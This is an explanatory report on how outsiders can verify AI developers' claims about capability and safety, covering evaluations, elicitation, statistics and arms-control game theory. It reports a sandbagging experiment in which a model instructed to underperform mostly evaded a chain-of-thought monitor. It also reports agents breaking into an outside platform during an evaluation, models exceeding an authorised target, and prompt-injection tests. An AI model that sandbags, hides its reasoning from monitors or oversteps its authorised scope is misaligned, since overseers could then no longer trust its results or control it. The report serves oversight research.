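# Verifying AI Developers' Claims About Capability and Safety

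## What AI developers claim and how their systems are tested

In AI governance, verification means establishing whether a specific claim or commitment is true without having to trust the party that made it. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), most of the claims to verify come from developers, the companies or other bodies that train the systems. Well-known developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When they release a new system, they publish figures for what it can do and statements about how dangerous it is and what they have done about the danger. Customers and governments act on these documents, though few of them could repeat the tests.

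### From training run to deployed system

The core of such a system is a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and returns an output, typically text, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a vast set of numbers that the developer finds through training. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of data, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned a good grade. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model in September 2026, describes this as the stage in which the company's models learn to work through a problem in an internal "chain of thought" before they answer.

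Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Outsiders are interested in it because training with more compute tends to produce a more capable model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier systems, has used that relationship to help decide which systems to test. The institute acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that this method could miss other systems that pose risks.

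During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who obtains a checkpoint can run the model without paying to train it, which is one reason to guard checkpoints closely. OpenAI encrypts Astra's. A model has no natural finishing point, and a developer may fine-tune it, or train it further on narrower material, before release or long after. The developer can also change what the system can do later without changing the weights, such as by giving it web search or letting it take in longer documents.

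Customers use a deployed system, which consists of a model, its tools and its safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the system from doing harm. Some are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A developer can therefore sell the same weights under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

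One product name can cover systems that behave differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), when Astra's safeguards flag an action in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may get a chance to review it. If the safeguards flag an action through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, the task stops. A claim about "Astra" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the weights and the safeguards around them.

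### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is any activity that measures or describes what an AI system can do or tends to do. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but open-ended answers need either a human expert or a second AI model that follows a rubric. The AI Security Institute calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts. To test agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, the institute has relied heavily on "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must find an item hidden in a target computer system. Scoring these tasks doesn't require judging the quality of the attempt, only checking whether the agent found the item.

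Other methods need people, such as red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the AI system and with existing tools such as internet search. These methods are closer to real use but narrower in scope. The most thorough testing in the institute's scheme can take several weeks, compared with a few days for automated testing.

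A score records what a system did in the test, which may be a good deal less than it could have done. Elicitation is the effort testers make to close that gap. They can reword the prompts, fine-tune the model for the task, break through its safeguards, or build scaffolding, software around the model that lets it manage files, say, or query itself repeatedly. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling open to a well-motivated actor. OpenAI likewise calls its results for Astra a lower bound. A low score may mean a weak model or a half-hearted test, and the number alone cannot separate the two. (The error can run the other way as well: testers who tune their methods on the very tasks they later score will overstate what the model can do.)

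A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately missed. The experiment is evidence that Astra can sandbag when instructed, not that it tends to do so on its own, but it still makes a low score on such a test somewhat less reassuring.

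A model's test score can depend on how refusals are counted. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology questions from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI systems for their potential to assist biological misuse. Astra scored 55.78%. Some of its failures were refusals, so OpenAI also computed a conservative upper figure of 63.11% by counting every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) put Astra's successor at about 61% on its Virology Capabilities Test, about three points above Astra, which places Astra near 58%. All three figures for Astra exceed OpenAI's warning line of 31%, an estimate of what a strong human expert would score, but the choice of method could decide whether a model with a score closer to the line crosses it. OpenAI acknowledges that its method made some of Astra's dangerous-capability scores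 jump because Astra refused more often than earlier models, without much change, in OpenAI's view, in what it could do.

SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra contains a starker example of a result that depends on the exact version tested. Companies that sell custom DNA screen their orders, and one of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether an AI agent can get around that screening. SecureBio received several variants of the model, all from one checkpoint but with different safeguards.

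| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards at all | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, version supplied after SecureBio's interim report | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

Every row accurately describes GPT-6.2 Astra. But a buyer who heard only the last row would not learn that, in the first version, the classifiers provided nearly all of the protection on this task. Users can sometimes trick classifiers, and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

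Test results also depend on how much time and money is spent on each task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model scored 65 on the firm's intelligence index, the highest of 74 models. The firm ran it at the "max" effort setting, where an average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. The score does not apply to the model at lower effort settings.

A careful measurement can still be used to support a conclusion it doesn't justify. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) warns policymakers that companies test models on narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities such as "reasoning". It recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Often they match poorly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met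 the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

### Four kinds of claim

Developers make most of their claims in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which capabilities the developer would regard as dangerous and what protections each would require. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and has levels named High and Critical. A system card accompanies a particular release and reports the tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, covers the model's training data, its use inside the company, its biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and its safeguards. Developers also revise cards after publication. OpenAI logged six revisions to the GPT-6 Astra card within its first month, one of which corrected health scores from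 a misconfigured test.

The most familiar kind of claim is a test score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scores can also describe how a model tends to behave. The announcement reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

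A developer may instead state whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended targets and work out how to exploit them, largely unsupervised. The same card places Astra below High for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI had rated the next-generation GPT-6.2 Astra High in that category, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, remained below the threshold.

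Developers use a good deal of judgement in deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative marks on three of four tests for the High biological level. OpenAI suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to be informative, and treated the model as High as a precaution. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews system cards at length, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biological threshold, but objected to its decision on one of the autonomy thresholds. He also could not tell what higher number would have changed Anthropic's answer on biology. If a developer never sets that number, an outsider can repeat every test and still not know whether the threshold claim is true.

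Developers also claim that their safeguards work. OpenAI reports that the success rate of Astra's defences against indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In this type of attack, someone plants malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI's own automated attacker produced the attacks, so the percentages don't show how Astra would fare against an inventive outside attacker. The company also brought in an outside firm for further tests.

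The last group of claims concerns the developer's own conduct. OpenAI tightened its internal controls after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, and again when it judged that Astra might reach the Critical level. It states that it paused all internal workloads that did not comply with the new safeguards until they did. No test of the finished model could confirm this, because any evidence would be in the company's logs and its staff's memories.

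### Who relies on the claims, and what they cannot see

Stanford HAI argues that decisions about regulation, funding and deployment are already based on questionable interpretations of benchmark results. Other groups also have a stake in whether developers' claims are accurate. A hospital or bank choosing a model needs to know that the safeguards work in the version it will run. An insurer covering the damage an AI agent might do has to price the risk, and a regulator has to decide whether a developer has followed its own framework. A company or government considering whether to slow down for the sake of safety would want to know that its rivals had really done the same.

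*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the number of weights, the architecture, the training data or the training methods. Users of a closed model cannot inspect its weights or confirm that the checkpoint they are using is the one the developer tested. They also cannot tell whether the developer ran other tests without publishing the results, or has a stronger model that it has not announced.

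Outside auditors, including some who now work within the companies, can see more than the public can, but often have little time to examine it. SecureBio had four days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its preliminary findings. The AI Security Institute examined how easily overseers could monitor GPT-6 Astra, but did not have enough time to finish testing the model as an agent. It had also planned to rely on summaries of the model's reasoning in its cyber evaluations, but found that they were missing from up to 80% of some long runs.

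The hospital, the insurer, the regulator, the rival and the foreign government all read much the same document, written by the developer, which has the most to gain from a favourable reading. How could any of them know whether a claim in it is true?

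## Measuring a system and checking a claim about it

Evaluating a model means finding out what it can do, while verifying a claim means checking whether what another party has said about the model is true. People tend to call both "testing", and both may use the same tasks and computers. But a developer can honestly report a poor measurement, or measure a model well and then misreport the result, which better tests would not prevent.

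### How verification got its meaning in AI governance

By 2020 many AI companies had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the companies followed them. To address this, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers go further and make verifiable claims, which it defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. The paper compared the situation with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions that surround aviation, not because of manufacturers' publicity about safety.

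A statement has to be fairly precise to meet this definition. Brundage and colleagues listed typical claims, including promises to follow specified data protocols and to act in line with society's interests. An investigator could show that a company had broken its data protocol. But it is hard to imagine a finding that everyone would accept as showing that a company had acted against society's interests, so that promise is barely verifiable, if at all. The definition is less strict about evidence, since it requires only evidence about how likely a claim is to be true, not certainty. Even so, the group accepted that some important claims cannot be verified.

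*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) separates verification from measurement more sharply, treating "assessment" and "verification" as different capacities that a regulator or auditor might need. In its training data example, assessment means trying to uncover what data a developer used to train a model, while verification means trying to confirm or refute the claim that the developer trained a given model on a given dataset. Verification has only two possible answers, but it has its own difficulty. An auditor may find nothing harmful or copyrighted in the dataset when the developer in fact trained the model on a different one.

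The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, defines verification in general as the ability of one party to "attest to the actions of another party". "Attest" is slightly imprecise, because people can attest to things they have not checked. For AI, the board's list of claims to verify covers training runs, safety tests, computing resources, the uses of a deployed system and the results of evaluations. An evaluation result can therefore itself need verifying. The board's definition also requires that the check not compromise the system's security or the developer's proprietary information.

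In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether "a specific claim, commitment, or property", such as a figure for training compute, is true. They use "evaluation" to cover both an AI system and the organisation that runs it. The audits they propose would include both verification and evaluation, which they together call "assessment". Reuel and colleagues use "assessment" for something close to evaluation alone.

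Distrust is the reason for all of these definitions, though none of them mentions it. One question behind the 2020 report was how a developer could verify that its competitors were not cutting corners. The 2026 paper calls for auditors to become confident enough to rule out deception as well as error. In computer science, the party that makes a claim and supplies evidence for it is called the prover, and the party that checks the claim is called the verifier.

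### Two other meanings of the word

In computer science, "verification" often means formal verification, a mathematical proof that a technical claim is true. A programmer might prove, for example, that a program never writes outside the memory set aside for it. The conclusion is certain if the proof's assumptions hold. Brundage and colleagues explained in 2020 that they were using the word more loosely, because most of the claims that interested them were unlikely ever to meet that standard.

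Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a product meets its specification. Reuel and colleagues take their definition from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and it covers compliance with a regulation, requirement, specification or imposed condition. The engineers who do the checking often work for the firm that built the product. A brake manufacturer that measures stopping distances against its own drawings has verified its brakes in this sense, even if nobody outside the firm learns the result or has any reason to believe it.

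A brake is also built to a specification, but nobody writes one for how well a language model can hack, since that ability emerges in training. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that developers do not know what a system will be able to do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. A developer that claims its model is a poor hacker is therefore reporting something it has tried to discover, and may be wrong without having lied.

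### One claim in seven parts

Suppose a developer announces, "Our deployed model scores under 20% on this hacking test." The test consists of 100 capture-the-flag tasks, each set on a practice computer, and the developer says the model solved 15 of them. A regulator has decided that models scoring below 20% need no special protection against misuse, so if the claim is true, the developer doesn't have to add any.

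Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence examine statements like this one by breaking the main claim into smaller claims and linking each to evidence through an explicit argument. Anything left without support counts as an assumption. Brundage and colleagues drew on this method for AI in 2020. Applied to the hacking score, it yields at least seven smaller claims.

| What has to be true | How it could be false |
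|---|---|
| The tested model is the deployed one | The developer tested an earlier checkpoint, or one with stricter safeguards |
| The test ran as described | The model had less time or fewer tools than the report states |
| The published score is correct | The model solved 31 tasks and the report gives 15 |
| Elicitation was adequate | Better prompts or scaffolding would have raised the score |
| The report is complete | The developer ran the test several times and left out the worse results |
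| The test supports the conclusion | The tasks have little to do with real hacking |
| The claim still holds today | The developer has since changed the model or its tools |

Any of these can fail through an honest mistake. A developer that wanted to mislead the regulator could also choose whichever one the regulator was least able to check.

Even when everyone is honest, an outsider who repeats a developer's test a month later may be testing a different model. Reuel and colleagues note that companies frequently update the models they host, and often replace earlier versions without notice. If the developer reported 15% and the outsider gets 24%, the developer may have lied, or it may have updated the model in the meantime. The gap could also be due to chance, since one unchanged model given two fresh sets of 100 tasks would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten.

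Time matters for the same reason. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors attach conditions to each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. For the hacking score, one condition might be that the developer has not given the model any new tools.

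A test is valid if it supports the conclusion drawn from it, and Reuel and colleagues describe several kinds of validity. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the model and not an accident of the method, such as a practice computer that crashed halfway through. It has construct validity if the tasks capture the concept they are meant to measure. If the model could pass by remembering published solutions, the test would measure memory as much as hacking. It has ecological validity if the results carry over to conditions outside the test, where real networks have staff who may notice an intruder. Developers also use benchmarks to guide their work on a model, which makes its later scores on the same benchmarks harder to interpret.

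Stanford HAI adds that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Its researchers distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which cannot. High accuracy in arithmetic is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but weak evidence that it is intelligent. The developer worded its sentence about the hacking test carefully, reporting only a score. But the regulator wants to know whether the model would be much use to a criminal, and it must itself infer this from the score unless the developer supplies an argument.

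### Honest reports and sound measurements

Even if the developer tested the right model, ran the test as described and counted correctly, the model's score is uncertain because the tasks are a sample of the many that the test's designers could have written. If the model solved 15 of 100 tasks, it would have scored somewhat differently on another hundred of the same kind. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. Here, the interval runs from about 9% to 23%.

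The regulator's line of 20% falls inside that range. A model whose true success rate was exactly 20% would score 15 or lower about 13 times in 100. The developer's claim is true of the tasks tested, but the evidence does not establish it for tasks of this kind in general, which is how the regulator will read it. With 300 tasks and the same 15% success rate, the top of the interval would fall just below 20%, and the claim would have reasonable support, though only for similar tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a score allows statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, but the tasks that matter in the real world do not come from a test set.

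The same arithmetic shows how an omission can mislead. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20%, and the developer runs the test five times, with 100 fresh tasks each time. The chance that the lowest of the five results is 15% or less is about one half. If the developer published only that result, every figure in its report would be accurate. An auditor who compared the published run with its logs would find that they matched. To discover the problem, the auditor would need to know about the other four runs.

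This is why completeness has its own row in the table. Brundage and colleagues write that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Checking what a developer has published for errors does not reveal what it left out.

In the opposite case, a developer's testers prepare their tasks with care, spend weeks on elicitation and ask outside specialists to review the method. The model solves 31 tasks out of 100, but the company publishes a score of 15%. The evaluation is excellent, but the published claim is false. Better evaluation science would not help the regulator, because the fault arose after the evaluation ended. It would help if an outsider could read the raw logs, or run the test on weights it knew to be the deployed ones. An employee might also report the discrepancy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts whistleblower protection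 as one of four routes to verification, alongside audits, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, and hardware mechanisms.

### What a machine-checked proof can settle

One good example is often enough to show that a model can do something. The clearest examples come from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every combination of values takes up to 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that the time required is exponential in the worst case. The model found a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

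OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Sceptics can run the checker on their own machines. Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's centre for AI standards and now heads an AI company, had already written in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) that anyone could download the proofs of ten earlier OpenAI results and verify them in minutes, while engineering, biotechnology and defence had nothing as good. Checking that the theorem is true does not require knowing whether OpenAI is honest, which checkpoint it used or how many failed attempts it discarded, so most of the table does not apply to that claim.

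People still have to read what the theorem states, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. Szeider (2026) did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound on the running time. He also calculated that the version of the new method that achieves the paper's main bound still tries every combination for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that a computer's memory could hold. The hypothesis is still false. But if a company advertised the result as a faster way to solve practical problems, the proof would not support that claim, for much the same reason that a test score may not support a conclusion about real hacking.

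A proof also doesn't show how anyone arrived at it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean. It also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had alleged that OpenAI tackled the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague, Levent Alpöge, were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, and checking the Lean file cannot show who is right. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) framed the dispute as being about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

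The amount of human help is just as hard to confirm. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. A member of staff who was not a mathematician asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas without success. He asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Mathematicians can check the result without Anthropic's cooperation, but anyone who wants to know what Claude can do unaided has to rely on the company's records to confirm that the prompts were that sparse.

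### Why absence is harder to prove

A developer cannot give sceptics a file that proves a model lacks an ability, as a mathematician can for a theorem. A theorem can cover infinitely many cases because mathematical objects have exact definitions. "Cannot help someone break into a hospital's network" has no such definition, so testers have to try examples, and there are too many to try them all. Reuel and colleagues illustrate the scale with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Its vocabulary contains about 50,000 fragments of text, so there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of only twenty fragments, compared with one estimate of 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe.

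Sampling gives limited assurance, because a model that fails every sampled task may still succeed for an attacker who tries many times. If a model fails all 100 tasks on the hacking test, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

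That calculation assumes the testers got the most out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can never be sure of this, so tests can set a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper bound. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, which was tested on exploiting buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, the model at first exploited only 5% of these flaws. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and all of them with several. A developer could have truthfully reported the 5% result for this model, and readers who concluded from it that the model was bad at this kind of hacking would have been badly wrong.

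One such case does not show how often testers miss by that much, and a failed search is still some evidence that the model lacks the ability. If testers' methods would reveal a dangerous ability nine times in ten when a model has it, then finding nothing cuts the odds that the model has it by a factor of ten. Someone who began at 50% should end at about 9%. But real testers have no good way to estimate that nine-in-ten figure. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has gone as far as it could.

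To conclude that a model is not dangerous because it failed a test, a developer needs other assumptions too. Barnett and Thiergart list two more for existing models. The testers must have thought of every way the model could cause harm, and the ability to do the test tasks must be necessary for causing harm in practice. The hacking test would not meet the second condition if the model could rob a bank by phoning its staff and talking them out of their passwords, even though it could not solve any of the tasks.

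Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers might justify these assumptions where the danger is human misuse. The testers then need only be better than the likely attackers at bringing out the model's abilities, and the developer can give them an advantage, such as a version without safety training that they may fine-tune, while the public gets only monitored access. The advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and it may be too small against a well-funded state. For a system that might act on its own, they see no comparable way to justify the assumptions. The testers would have to match whatever the system could do by itself, and it might deliberately fail the test. Researchers can set traps by giving a system a chance to do harm apparently unobserved. A system that tries to do the harm has shown that it is unsafe, but one that declines may have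 recognised the trap.

Claims about the next model are even weaker. Developers' safety plans tend to rely on precursors, which are lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and give a warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee that precursors will appear first, or that they will appear early enough for a scheduled test to detect them before the dangerous abilities emerge. They propose that regulators require developers to publish all such assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and that development stop if the defence is inadequate.

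Practice since 2024 has answered part of this. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra included a variant with no biological safeguards, which gave testers the sort of advantage over attackers that Barnett and Thiergart had in mind, and OpenAI now describes its own results for GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound. The results on deliberate underperformance are less encouraging. When instructed to hide its sandbagging, Astra mostly escaped a monitor that had caught its predecessor. Evaluators could also examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but Reuel and colleagues considered that approach largely untested in practice, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged in 2025 that the available techniques could not reliably verify a system's inner workings to other parties. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach an assurance level to their findings, so that readers know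 how much confidence to place in them and on what assumptions. That would make negative claims more candid, but it would not turn a lower bound into an upper one. The 2024 argument still limits what can be proved, though it is less persuasive as a reason to disregard a thorough test that finds nothing.

Negative claims about a developer's conduct are similarly hard to prove. A single document can expose an undisclosed training run, but auditors can't prove there was none by collecting more documents. Unlike a model's abilities, which nobody can list in full, a company's computing could conceivably be accounted for completely. The company has a finite number of computers, and the UN board notes that compute is physical, detectable and measurable. If an auditor knew the total capacity and could account for every hour of its use, none would remain for a secret training run.

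### Is the distinction artificial?

To check a developer's claim that its model scores under 20% on some kind of task, an outsider gives the model tasks of that kind and counts the successes. This is an evaluation, so verification may only be evaluation by someone other than the developer. Reuel and colleagues also describe verification as related to assessment.

Measuring a system and checking a claim about it overlap a lot when the claim is about ability, and the difference hardly matters among people who trust each other. But each can be done without the other. Hong tried out six models on real tasks from her job at Epoch AI, which didn't require checking anyone's claims about them. An auditor can compare a figure for training compute with a data centre's records without running the model.

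Even where measuring a system and checking a claim about it coincide, a specific claim changes how much evidence one needs. A researcher curious about hacking can stop at "15%, give or take seven points". The regulator has to know whether the model is above or below 20%, and showing that it is below takes about 12 successes or fewer in a test of 100 tasks. The regulator may also have to convince people who doubt the developer, and perhaps the outside testers too, so it matters whether the testers kept evidence that others can examine.

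The possibility of deception makes the largest difference. Suppose an outside laboratory repeats the hacking test and gets 17%. As a measurement, that agrees with the original 15%. But the laboratory reached the model through a connection the developer supplied, on dates the developer knew in advance, so the developer could have sent the requests to a weaker model. Chemists measuring a liquid's boiling point do not normally have to worry that the supplier will swap the sample during the measurement. Ten more runs over the same connection would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce the doubt about which model was tested.

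## Why rivals want promises they can check

Suppose two rival states agree to stop building more capable AI. Each may suspect the other of continuing in secret, and no court can force either to keep its word. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, argues that verification "will be essential" for AI governance to move from voluntary principles to credible joint action. The theory behind this view comes mostly from the study of arms control and is much older than frontier AI.

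### Two states that would both rather not race

The difficulty arises even if both states prefer a joint pause to a race, because each fears being the only one to pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an example with a leading and a following country. Each values its own survival at 1 and strategic control over the other at 4. If both pause, they split control equally and face a 10% chance of catastrophe. Pausing reduces each country's payoff by 0.2, so each expects 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40% and development reduces each payoff by 0.8, so each expects 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. If only one advances, it gets all the control and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. That country expects 3.2, while the one that paused expects 0.6.

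| Payoff to one country | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so they race and get 1.0 each when they could each have had 2.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, use the comparison to explain why states without verification may be unable to make deals they would all like.

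A promise to pause changes none of these numbers, but the risk of getting caught can. Let *g* be what a country gains by cheating, *p* the chance that its rival detects the cheating in time to act, and *L* the loss that then follows. The cheat's expected loss is *p* × *L*, so cheating does not pay if

*g* < *p* × *L*.

With *g* = 10 and *L* = 40, *p* must exceed 25%. If the gain doubles, so does the required chance of detection. If the gain is greater than the loss, even certain detection will not deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 by cheating. If its rival catches it and resumes the race, the cheating country's payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2, so the rival needs about a 32% chance of catching it. Gan points out that a country that cheated anyway would then get away with it 68% of the time. A government that found that risk unacceptable would want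 more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reach a fuller version of the condition from a model in which two states bargain repeatedly and one of them can arm in secret. If we ignore the lower weight that states give to later payoffs, it reads

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *G* is what the state gains if it does, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. *S* is the surplus the agreement creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, and it limits the reward a cheat can lose. The cheat loses that reward if it succeeds, because in the model everyone then learns of the new weapons. If it fails, monitors catch the attempt with probability τ, and it loses the reward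 then too.

The terms of an agreement therefore affect how closely the parties have to watch each other. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much more when the other side has none. A state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching than one that isn't, because its secret programme would probably succeed sooner.

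### A deadline for detection

Detecting a violation is of little use if the violator has already secured its advantage. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said the aim was to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side its benefit. The *p* in the compliance condition is therefore the chance of detecting a violation before it is too late to respond effectively.

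Such a deadline might come from the time a rival needs to catch up. In Gan's model, the following country starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly carries on, the follower has less to copy as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to draw level. The leader has that long to notice and restart. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32% chance over 12 months corresponds to an *m* of about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

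The window then shrinks. Gan assumes both countries keep adding computers during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the same gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
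| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring that was barely adequate on the first day would catch a cheat in time in only about 17% of cases. The countries could buy more monitoring, but neither will pay so much that the agreement becomes worth less to it than a race, which is worth 1.0 to each. In the example, they reach that limit in month 18.9. At half the cost of monitoring, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and at twice the cost it could never start. Even a one-month delay in restarting the leader's programme would bring the limit forward to month 14.8. Rivals that are more alike have even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, though still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

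These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations. The model also assumes that a follower wins something decisive just by overtaking a paused leader, although in the same simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final milestone first. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it held in every variation that had a window at all. It does depend on compute continuing to grow, so the window would shrink more slowly under an agreement that also limited new data centres.

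Faster checking eases the problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a case in which states can confirm each other's compliance almost in real time. A state that cheated would then need a decisive move it could complete extremely quickly, perhaps in hours.

### After detection, what?

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection would not deter a state from cheating unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. The possible consequences he examined included a reaction from world opinion and political or military measures by the injured country. The military measures might restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further. He later asked, "After detection—what?", and four decades on Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question,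 "After Detection—What?"*, still called this the fundamental question about compliance.

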